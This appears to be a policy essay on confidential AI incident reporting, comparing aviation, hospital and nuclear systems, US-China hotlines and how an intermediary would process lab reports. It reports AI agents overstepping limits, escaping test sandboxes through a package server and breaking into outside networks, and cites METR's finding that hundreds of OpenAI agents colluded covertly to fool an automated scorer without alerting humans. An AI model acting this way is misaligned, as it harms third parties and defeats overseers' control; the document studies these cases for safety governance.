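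This increase is less dramatic than it appears. GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group, gives separate figures for losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Controllers reported 40 to 50 of these, compared with 15 the year before, so reports of this serious kind of event roughly tripled. Most of the other new reports concerned events that controllers had not previously reported at all. Those reports are still useful, because one purpose of the system is to learn of minor problems early.

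Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) puts the increase in reports of flight operations at more than 75%. But the 2001 law also made reporting compulsory. Air traffic controllers received briefings about the new system and could file electronically. The protection may have made these changes acceptable, but it cannot alone explain the increase. The fall after 1997 is clearer evidence because, in Christensen's account, the main change was that outsiders could read the reports.

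Reporting also rose in hospitals that introduced protections for staff who report. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* cites a hospital where reports rose by 33.6% after it introduced an anonymous and confidential electronic system. *Effects of a special continuous quality improvement in nursing*, a retrospective before-and-after study, found that staff reported significantly more adverse events under a non-punitive system. That hospital had also set up a team to improve nursing quality, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

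This evidence makes it likely that people report less when they lose protection and more when they gain it. But it comes from pilots, controllers and nurses, and none of it tests whether a company would report its own failures.

Protection also does not fully explain how many reports come in. ASRS received about 38,000 a year in the early 2000s, according to Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. It received 45,603 in 2007 and 91,970 in 2016, but the waiver's conditions barely changed between the mid-1990s and 2021. Online filing and reports forwarded from airlines' own safety schemes probably account for some of the growth.

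### Why the counts do not measure danger

Voluntary reports can increase because more events happened, because people reported a larger share of them, or because several people reported the same one. NASA notes that if one area has more reported near collisions than another, it may simply have more pilots who know about ASRS. NASA treats the number of reports about a type of event as the minimum number of times it happened. The FAA says the data generally shouldn't be used to work out trends, but considers it very effective for identifying hazards.

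Danish reports of runway incursions show why report counts are hard to interpret. An incursion occurs when an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway without permission. The regulator ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002, and reports involving private aviation rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. Christensen describes this as a gradual improvement. The campaign may well have reduced incursions eventually, but greater awareness probably caused the initial rise, and people losing interest in reporting could explain some of the later fall.

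Hospitals have the same problem. *Patient safety in the operating room* attributes a rise in reports to a change in staff behaviour rather than more incidents. Yet *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) notes that English regulators used such reports to assess hospital safety. A hospital that encouraged its staff to report could therefore have looked more dangerous than one that discouraged them.

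An AI intermediary should never publish a ranking of labs by number of reports. A lab that filed forty reports might have worse safeguards than a lab that filed two, or it might have better monitoring. If investors or regulators assumed its safeguards were worse, the lab would have a reason to look less hard for problems.

### A lab's choice in numbers

A simple model with invented numbers can show when a lab would report. Suppose a lab's agent has broken into another company's network and only the lab knows. If the lab stays silent, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will discover the break-in and the lab will lose 100 through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. Its expected loss is therefore 20. If it reports openly, it will lose only 40 because it came forward, but that loss is certain. The lab stays silent because 20 is less than 40.

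A confidential report costs 2 to prepare. If it leaks, the lab loses 40, as it would from an open report. The expected cost is therefore 2 plus 40 times the chance of a leak, which is less than 20 as long as that chance is below 45%.

The result depends heavily on how likely outsiders are to discover the break-in:

| Chance that outsiders discover it | Expected cost of silence | Confidential reporting is cheaper if the chance of a leak is below |
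|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | Never cheaper |
| 5% | 5 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 20% |
| 20% | 20 | 45% |
| 30% | 30 | 70% |
| 50% | 50 | Always cheaper |

Once the chance of discovery exceeds 40%, an open report also leaves a lab better off than silence. Outside detection and confidentiality can therefore partly substitute for each other. A lab that expects outsiders to find out will report even to an intermediary that often leaks, but the less likely discovery seems, the better the intermediary must be at keeping secrets.

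Most near misses are at the top of the table. If an agent tried to leave its test environment and failed, outsiders would have almost no chance of discovering it, and reporting it might not be worth the effort even with perfect confidentiality. The intermediary could make reporting easier or offer something in return, such as early access to what other labs had learned. GovAI has recommended better ways of tracing agents to their operators, but these would help more with break-ins than with near misses.

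The model leaves out the possibility that outsiders discover the break-in even after the lab has reported it in confidence. If the lab would still lose 100 in that case, reporting would add 2 to its expected loss of 20, so it would do better to stay silent.

Reporting benefits the lab only if it helps when the incident comes out. Suppose the lab could prove that it had reported promptly, and therefore lost 40 instead of 100. With a 20% chance of discovery, a confidential report would have a lower expected loss than silence if the chance of a leak was below about 31%. The stamped strip gives pilots this kind of benefit when the FAA learns of a violation some other way. An AI intermediary could give labs a similar dated receipt, but regulators, courts or customers would have to treat it as a reason for leniency.

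### Pilots and companies

The comparison with pilots has a serious weakness. A pilot who breaks a rule may lose the right to fly, and the FAA can remove that fear because it imposes the penalty. A lab worries more about lawsuits, investors and rivals, and no regulator can protect it from them. Regulators also have few fines to waive, and those imposed by American states are trivial for a large lab. A safe harbour from the EU's fines would be worth much more.

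NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on ASRS. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Having a trusted receiver was evidently not enough to get most companies to join. The aviation model has spread more easily between countries, at least 12 of which had similar systems by 2017.

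Wei and Heim doubt that the model would suit AI. Labs compete intensely and are already reluctant to share details of their models and training data, though other labs would need some of those details to learn from an incident. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but they barely exist in the AI industry. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) also warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting.

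Companies may also withhold the incidents that matter most. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Managers tended to disclose the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones. A voluntary channel for AI incidents could likewise collect mostly minor failures and give its members a false impression of how well their safeguards work.

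Denmark combined protection with a duty to report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes a similar combination in the EU's 2014 aviation regulation, which has mandatory and voluntary reporting and requires authorities to remove identifying details.

A law could do something similar for labs by penalising concealment more heavily than the incident itself. In the model, a fine of 30 for hiding an incident that outsiders later discovered would raise the expected cost of silence from 20 to 26. A confidential report would then cost the lab less than silence if the chance of a leak was below 60%, compared with 45% without the fine. The regulator would impose the fine, and the intermediary would only issue the receipt that protected the lab from it.

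This would make the channel less voluntary, but purely voluntary reporting has often been incomplete. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that healthcare's reliance on voluntary reporting left incidents unreported and produced data that researchers could not compare. CSET recommends combining mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and reports from the public.

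A mandatory rule would have to be precise. Wei and Heim cite research on American data breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Some companies used the exemption to avoid reporting breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. A lab's lawyers would look for similar loopholes in the definition of a near miss.

### Reports from a lab's own staff

Engineers at a lab are more like pilots than the lab itself is, because they see failures directly, may have contributed to them, and can suffer personally for admitting it. The OpenAI team that saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages in late May might have needed only an afternoon to describe what it saw. A report from the company would probably have had to go through managers and lawyers first.

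Some labs already have internal channels. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab where staff report worrying model behaviour on an internal chat platform and can anonymously report breaches of the lab's rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one lab's framework because its policy for raising concerns guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. These channels can help a lab fix a problem, but they do not warn other labs.

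Staff should therefore be able to report to the intermediary too. Their accounts would also help it check the lab's reports. If several engineers described a break-in their employer had never reported, the intermediary would know that the lab's reports were incomplete. ASRS benefits from hearing from different groups. Pilots filed about 69% of the 8,846 reports it received in February 2026, but it also heard from 1,302 flight attendants, 266 controllers and 260 mechanics, who may notice things that pilots miss.

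Protecting an engineer would be harder than protecting a pilot, because the FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence, but the intermediary cannot stop a lab from firing someone. Legislators would need to add the intermediary to the recipients covered by state whistleblower laws and override confidentiality agreements that prevent staff from reporting.

Even then, a lab might guess who had written a report, because only a few people may have worked on the test it described. Wei and Heim found that fear of identification persists even when reports are anonymous. This fear can also discourage people from reporting inside their organisation if it must later pass their names to the government. An engineer reporting to the intermediary might have to wait until more colleagues knew about the incident, or leave out details useful to other labs.

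The survey in *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* suggests what might persuade staff to report. More than half of the nurses wanted an explicit no-blame policy, anonymous or confidential reporting, a promise that reports would not affect their appraisals, and feedback on what happened next. Fewer asked for shorter forms. Only 4.3% said nothing would change their behaviour. Nurses might not act on these stated intentions, but engineers could plausibly share their preference for protection over convenience.

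The intermediary would need to distinguish safety reports from accusations. Connell says ASRS is not a whistleblowing system. An engineer could use the AI channel to explain why a safeguard failed, and go to a regulator to allege that managers had broken the law. Some reports would do both, for example if managers had told the engineer to delete the logs of a break-in. ASRS tells users in advance that it will forward reports of crimes and accidents with the reporter's name attached. An AI intermediary should also tell staff in advance what it would pass on, so that they could choose where to report before revealing anything.

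Labs might refuse to join a body that also accepted reports from their employees. As a compromise, each lab could forward its internal safety reports to the intermediary, as the FAA allows aviation organisations to do with ASRS, while its staff kept the right to report directly. A lab that already forwarded its engineers' reports would have less to fear from reports the engineers sent directly.

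## Whether states would report, and what nuclear reporting shows

Nuclear reporting is closer to the proposal than aviation reporting is, because governments as well as companies report their failures to international bodies, often in confidence. They began doing this only after disasters that better sharing of earlier warnings might have prevented.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but realised their mistake in time. Eighteen months later, the crew at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, misread the same signs, and part of the core melted.

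The Soviet Union had a similar warning in 1983, when engineers found that in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly raise its power. Nobody had corrected the fault by April 1986, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know about it when they pressed the shutdown button and the reactor exploded.

### Four nuclear reporting systems

The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours about Chernobyl. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout on 28 April, two days after the explosion, and Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which now has more than 120 parties.

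The Convention applies when an accident may send enough radiation across a border to matter for another state's safety. The government responsible must "forthwith" notify the states that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then add what it knows about the cause and the likely spread. The government may supply some of these details in confidence, but the IAEA must pass the warning on to other governments.

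The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run a separate channel for sharing lessons, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. A coordinator in each country, usually at the nuclear regulator, writes up events that plant operators in other countries could learn from. Outsiders cannot read the reports, though the two agencies publish a summary every few years.

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO circulates accounts of events among its members and sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes staff from other companies, watches the operators at work and rates the plant. INPO shares the ratings privately at a meeting of the companies' chief executives, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

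The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has done similar work internationally since 1989. Its members include the operators of commercial nuclear plants in the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

| System | Who reports | What it receives | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | Governments | Accidents that could spread radiation to another state | The IAEA and other governments |
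| International Reporting System | Governments, usually through the regulator | Events with lessons for other plants | Participating governments, and experts and operators they admit |
| INPO | American operators | Events, plus the findings of its own visits | Members see event reports; the plant's owner sees the findings, and the regulator's inspectors may read them on site |
| WANO | Operators worldwide | Events, plus the findings of peer reviews | Members see event reports; the findings go to the operator reviewed |

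### How well they have complied

States have complied least with the Convention when they could plausibly deny that anything had happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked governments about it, and none reported an event that could explain it. Masson and colleagues (2019) traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses spent fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia denied that Mayak was responsible. The concentrations in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could also have argued that the Convention did not require notification.

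The Convention also does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons. The five states that then acknowledged having such weapons said they would report these accidents voluntarily, but a state can easily break such a promise. In August 2019 an explosion during a Russian weapons test on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists. Russian officials gave changing accounts of what had exploded. Several Russian stations that normally send radiation data to the organisation that monitors nuclear tests then stopped transmitting, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary.

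Compliance with the International Reporting System is harder to judge, because nobody knows how many events governments left out. Participating countries together have recently filed fewer than 100 reports a year, for more than 400 reactors. They report only events they consider instructive, so a low number does not prove concealment. But some countries report much more than others, and the Nuclear Energy Agency has published several studies of events that recurred even though operators could have learned from earlier ones.

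The companies have a better record, partly because INPO and WANO send people to look at the plants. Even so, private criticism did not always work, and in one case it carried more weight after a regulator had acted. According to Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), INPO spent years warning the owner of Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, about how it ran the plant. Little changed until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, shut the plant in 1987 after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the company's directors, and its top managers left.

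INPO has also had to defend its confidentiality in court. It gave the NRC its event reports on condition that the agency did not publish them, and a campaign group sued for them. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold the reports because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material. The ruling protects a voluntary report from a records request, but it does not create an evidentiary privilege.

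Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, WANO reviewed plants too rarely and looked mainly at how companies ran them. It did not examine basic design, such as whether a plant could withstand a large tsunami. WANO has since widened its reviews and made them more frequent.

Two features of nuclear power would be hard to reproduce for AI. Other states can detect fallout that crosses their borders, so a government expects its neighbours to find out about a large accident even if it tries to hide it. An AI agent that enters a foreign network may leave traces that nobody notices. Nuclear regulators also license and inspect every commercial reactor, so they usually know what went wrong before they report to the IAEA. No government has comparable knowledge of what happens inside an AI lab.

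### Carnegie and Carson on international secrets

A state may want an international body to act on information that the state doesn't want to reveal. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a "disclosure dilemma" in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). A spy satellite's photograph of a hidden reactor, for example, would help inspectors, but it would also show the state that built the reactor how much the satellite can see. Companies have a similar problem in trade disputes, where the evidence that would win the case may include prices and costs they want to keep from rivals.

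Carnegie and Carson argue that states and companies will disclose more to an international body that can keep secrets. They test the argument on nuclear proliferation, war crimes, trade and foreign investment. They use archives, interviews and comparisons of what governments shared before and after a body gained ways to protect that information.

The IAEA is the most relevant case. Until inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the agency relied mainly on governments' own declarations. It then became more willing to accept intelligence from member states and better at protecting it, and the United States shared more. In a closed session in February 1993, the IAEA's governing board saw American satellite images of undeclared North Korean sites. The agency demanded an inspection, which North Korea refused.

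The war crimes tribunals offered a different protection. Under Rule 70 of the Yugoslavia tribunal, prosecutors could accept information in confidence, but could use it only to find other evidence unless the provider agreed to its release. A government could, for example, tell investigators where to find a mass grave without revealing whose phone it had tapped to learn the location.

This evidence warrants caution. The discovery in Iraq frightened governments into wanting stronger inspections, so they might have shared more with the IAEA even without the new protections. Their willingness to share may also have been part of the reason the protections were introduced. States with large intelligence services have the most to offer, which lets them choose the targets. A government that handles other states' secrets may also abuse the arrangement. In 1999 newspapers reported that the United States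 had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government.

The main limitation of this evidence for an AI intermediary is that the intelligence shared in the nuclear and war crimes cases incriminated somebody else. The United States, for example, shared pictures of North Korea's reactors. Governments and companies did disclose sensitive facts about themselves in the trade and investment cases, but they did so to win disputes. Carnegie and Carson's findings therefore make it fairly likely that a state would tell a trusted body about an AI agent that had attacked it from abroad, but they are much weaker evidence that it would report its own failures.

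### A direct line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have so far chosen to talk directly. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recommended direct communication in June 2024, shortly after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first official talks on AI. The two governments held no further official talks on AI for two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the gap remarkable given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents.

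President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, then published *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which proposes a channel to accompany the dialogue. The two countries would use it voluntarily to share urgent technical facts, without enforceable commitments. It would cover risks that both countries share, such as a malfunction, a loss of control or the theft of a model by criminals. The governments would use other channels to discuss attacks that one had clearly launched against the other.

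They suggest that the State Department run the American end with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's main contact with the labs. China's foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are more likely to stop when relations worsen. They also want officials to exchange routine messages, so the line already works when an emergency comes.

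The plan responds to the poor record of crisis hotlines between China and the United States. According to Elmgren and Koh, American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China left a separate defence line unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. Even when both sides want to talk, a call on the defence line requires 48 hours' notice.

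That would be far too slow for the worst AI incidents. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that experts in both countries have warned of an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network or launching a military cyber operation. In either case, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

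Elmgren and Koh define an incident much more narrowly than the proposed intermediary would, as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. Their definition would exclude the Medicare and Philadelphia cases and any near miss.

A shorter proposal, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, sets a lower threshold. Governments would report within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. Reports would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, and a working group of developers from both countries would review them. Each country's AI companies would therefore see the other country's failures, which seems likely to discourage reporting. However, under the proposal an international institute would eventually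 take over coordination.

### Where the official talks stand

The US and China held their first official dialogue on AI since 2024 in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the president's preferred name for it.

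On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents at the next round of US-China AI talks, in Shenzhen. Six days later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

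Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI there, while Xi asked the two countries to address its security risks together. Neither position rules out a hotline. But turning an agreement to build one into a line that officials answer at any hour takes further work, and no public announcement seems to have settled the details by early December.

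The AI talks' connection to trade is a weakness. Bessent is the Treasury secretary, the first dialogue was part of tariff negotiations, and the September summit extended the two countries' trade truce by only two months, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. If the truce collapses, either side could suspend the AI talks in protest and lose little by doing so.

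Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular meetings with a narrow scope to make U.S.-China AI talks more durable. Officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists would agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They model this on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea. The precedent is imperfect, because China cancelled those meetings after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and they did not resume until 2024.

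### Singapore's proposal

On 28 October, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested something closer to a shared reporting system. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot* (2026) describes the plan, which draws on aviation. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what to share about each. They would then explore how to collect and exchange the information securely, and use the results to decide whether a wider framework is practical.

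Wong wants to include serious failures and near misses that existing laws do not cover. He also points out that governments and businesses that use AI see failures of their own, although most of what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers. A pilot could therefore start with users' experience, which would suit countries without a frontier lab.

The proposal had no list of backers. The obvious candidates are Singapore, the European Commission and the 21 other countries that signed a declaration in September calling for human control of frontier AI. But signing a declaration commits a government to much less than reporting its own failures, and nothing seems to have launched by early December. Wong also left open whether countries would send reports to one another or to a neutral intermediary, which is the choice that matters most here.

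Some experts support an intermediary. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, held in London in December 2025. One recommendation was to set up trusted intermediaries that collect sensitive reports from companies and governments and share them in anonymised or aggregated form. The recommendations were not a consensus, and participants disagreed about whether countries with different legal systems and attitudes to risk could build a common reporting system.

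### What a third party would add

Suppose an American lab's agent gets into the computers of a Chinese port during a test, and the port's engineers notice. With a direct line, Beijing could ask Washington whether it was responsible, but Washington might not know. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, often suggested as a model for this line, let the United States and Russia exchange arms control notices. Those centres carry news of what governments themselves have done, whereas companies do most frontier AI research, as Al-Sayed (2026) explains in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*. The American government learned of some of this year's break-ins only when companies chose to report them.

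An intermediary that also heard from labs might be able to explain the intrusion. If the lab had already reported that one of its agents had left a test and entered an unknown network, the intermediary could compare the dates and technical traces with the port's report. It could then ask the lab for permission to tell both governments that the intrusion was an accident. Neither government could match the two incidents on its own unless the lab had told it what happened. Comparing reports could also show that an American and a Chinese lab had suffered the same failure, which each would be reluctant to disclose to a rival.

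This advantage depends on labs reporting quickly, and the Hugging Face case is discouraging. OpenAI did not realise for about a week that its agents were the attackers, so during that time an intermediary would have had no report from OpenAI to match.

A third party could also keep working when two governments stop speaking. The IAEA placed staff at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine in September 2022, six months after Russian troops captured it, and dealt with both Russia and Ukraine about its safety. But third parties can lose access. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Direct channels between governments sometimes survive a breakdown in relations. When Russia stopped sending data under its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would still give notice of ballistic missile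 launches under a 1988 agreement. Routine exchanges about a narrow subject may do as much to keep communication going as a third party does.

The third possible benefit is anonymity for the sender. A government that admits a failure directly to its rival reveals that the failure was its own. If it tells an intermediary instead, other members might learn only that an agent had disabled its monitoring in a certain way. A body with two members would offer little anonymity, since each would know that any report it had not filed came from the other. Twenty members would offer more, but few of those countries would have frontier labs, so readers could still guess the origin of a report about an advanced unreleased model.

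An intermediary is slower than a direct message because it has to read the report, decide what it may pass on and perhaps ask for consent. That might take a day if all goes well, which is too slow to help a government that has minutes to decide whether it is under attack. The sender also loses control over the wording, timing and security of the message. An intermediary holding reports from several powers would be a very attractive target for their spies.

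The intermediary should therefore supplement the hotline rather than replace it. A government should use the hotline to say that it was responsible for an incident and that the incident was an accident. It could send the intermediary a fuller account weeks later, when it knows which safeguard failed. Near misses could go to the intermediary alone, because they need no urgent response and the officials who run the hotline are unlikely to want them.

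### Reports of harm from abroad

States are most likely to report incidents in which they are the victim. If an unknown agent has entered a government's hospitals or ports, the government wants to know who operated the agent and whether it will come back. Reporting the incident would reveal no failure by the government except weak security. Carnegie and Carson's evidence applies best to this kind of report.

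Intelligence agencies would still object to some reports. A report that an intruder spent four hours in a network shows that the victim can detect such an intruder, and perhaps which systems the victim monitors. It may also reveal a weakness that the government has not yet fixed. The victim could reduce the risk by describing the intruder's behaviour but not how it was detected, much as providers of intelligence under Rule 70 could withhold their sources. That description would probably be enough for the intermediary to look for a match.

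Governments might also abuse the channel by sending accusations against their rivals. The ICRC avoids much of this problem by rarely passing on one side's complaints. An AI intermediary could accept the facts of an intrusion but decline to rule on who was responsible, which would also make it less useful for discrediting a rival. Governments would sometimes make their accusations publicly instead.

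The larger gap is that victims do not always notice incidents. Australia did not know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI wrote to it, so it could not have reported the breach before then, even to an intermediary it trusted completely.

### Reports on a state's own labs

A government has more mixed motives when the incident involves a lab under its jurisdiction. It might report to stop a foreign victim from mistaking an accident for an attack, to show that it has its companies under control, or to get other countries to report in return. But reporting would expose a company that the government probably regards as a national asset, and the details could reveal how capable that company's unreleased models are.

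In the nuclear industry, governments file such reports regularly because their regulators know the plants well and a report rarely discloses anything of military value. Neither condition holds for frontier AI. Al-Sayed argues that a channel between governments is pointless unless they also regulate their labs and hold them accountable. That is a little too strong, since a government could pass on what a lab tells it voluntarily, but it would then know only what the lab had chosen to disclose. China's government may be better placed to learn what labs don't volunteer. Elmgren and Koh note that its Cyberspace Administration assesses models before release and that its national emergency plan now covers AI security incidents.

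Governments would probably report on their labs when an incident was already public or a foreign victim was about to discover it. They are much less likely to report secret incidents, particularly if a rival's officials would receive the reports. It would be more realistic for a government to let its labs report to the intermediary themselves. American and Chinese labs might worry that sharing technical details about an advanced model would breach export controls or secrecy laws, so their governments could give them written permission to send specified kinds of information. That would be easier for a government than filing the reports itself, and the intermediary would hear from the people who know what happened.

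### Reports on a state's own systems

Governments are least likely to report failures of AI systems they use themselves, especially in their armed forces. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a case that CNN revealed in September. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

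Other armed forces could learn a great deal from that near miss, including how the false claim entered the report, who checked it and how far the preparations went before someone found the error. An enemy would want the same details, because they would reveal how American commanders use AI and how someone might mislead them. China would have been especially interested because the ship was Chinese. The Pentagon seems very unlikely to send such an account to a body that China also trusted.

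Even talks about safety have intelligence value. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials say the dialogue offers Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably read that argument and conclude that they might learn similar things about the United States. Each side therefore has a reason to attend, but also a reason to say little about itself.

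Civilian agencies are more likely to report. If a tax authority's AI agent deleted records or a health ministry's chatbot gave out patients' details, the report would be embarrassing but of little use to an enemy. Singapore's pilot could start with cases like these, and a government that wanted others to join could file the first few reports itself.

An intermediary would do best to exclude military systems openly from its reporting requirements, as the Early Notification Convention excluded nuclear weapons, and to invite voluntary reports about them. This would leave out some of the most dangerous incidents, but a rule that formally covered military systems would probably keep the major powers from joining, or get them used to leaving incidents out from the start.

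## What the intermediary does with a report

The intermediary has to turn a report from a lab or government into something others can use, without letting them work out who sent it. Suppose a lab is testing whether its model can break into an imaginary logistics company. The test computers are supposed to have no internet access, but they can fetch software from the lab's package server, a store of approved programs. An agent finds that the server also forwards requests to the internet. It searches for the imaginary company, finds a real one with the same name and tries a common password on its login page. The password fails, and an engineer sees an alert and stops the test. The real company notices nothing. Four days later, the lab reports the incident to the intermediary as a near miss.

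### The first few days

The intermediary's staff first need to check that the lab sent the report, because someone else could send a false one in its name. They phone a contact the lab chose when it joined. They then store the lab's name in one system and the technical account in another, linked only by a case number, so most analysts never learn whose report they are reading. This separation fails if the account names the lab's own tools or an unreleased model, so the form should include an instruction to leave those names out.

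A first report needs to cover only what happened, when, and whether the weakness is still open. The form should not require a cause at this stage. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished analysis produce premature and unreliable reports.

Next, the staff decide how urgent the report is. They should base this on who could suffer the same failure tomorrow. Ranking by the harm done would put this report last. Other labs may use the same package server with the same settings, so the report is urgent even though the password failed. But an analyst can imagine some risk to others in almost any report, and if every report is marked urgent, the staff will miss the cases that really are. They could reserve the top category for weaknesses that another organisation could check for and fix that week.

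An analyst then phones the lab to ask which settings let the request through, whether the agent reached any other sites, and how many earlier tests the lab has searched for the same behaviour. The last question matters because even an honest lab may not know about all its earlier incidents. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered other organisations' systems in January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The company had disclosed three similar incidents on 30 July, and it scanned about 481 million transcripts to find all four. But a lab that has to answer questions for a month about a failed password may not report the next near miss.

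The real logistics company may need a warning so that it can check its logs for other login attempts, and the lab should be the one to give it. The intermediary can set a deadline for the warning and ask the lab to confirm that it was sent. If the lab refuses, the intermediary's staff have to choose between keeping their promise of confidentiality to the lab and protecting the company.

The other labs need to know about the package server but not the details of the incident, so the intermediary could just ask them to check whether their test computers can reach an outside address through it. SAFE's shortest draft deadline, four business days, would be slow for a weakness that is still open. A quick warning may be wrong, for instance if the fault lay in one lab's unusual settings, but then the other labs would have wasted only an hour or two. Wrongly blaming a particular product would do more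 damage, so the staff should speak to its maker before naming it.

### Believing the lab or asking for its logs

The intermediary can accept the lab's account, ask for logs or send investigators. Analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System accept pilots' reports. One mistaken report does little damage there because more than 10,000 arrive each month, but an AI intermediary might have to warn every lab based on a single report.

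The intermediary can still take the report about the package server on trust, because each lab can test its own server. It should ask for logs when its advice would be burdensome to follow, such as suspending a whole category of tests. But logs can be misleading if the lab picks the wrong ones or an agent has altered them. Both problems arose when outsiders examined OpenAI's records of the attack on Hugging Face.

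### What six days at OpenAI yielded

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages through OpenAI's package server. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many knew that the attack went beyond their task. METR found a handful that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

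The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* recounts that OpenAI first said its models broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. A lab that believed the first explanation might secure its answer keys, but after reading METR's it would also check its tests for impossible tasks, which is probably the more useful precaution.

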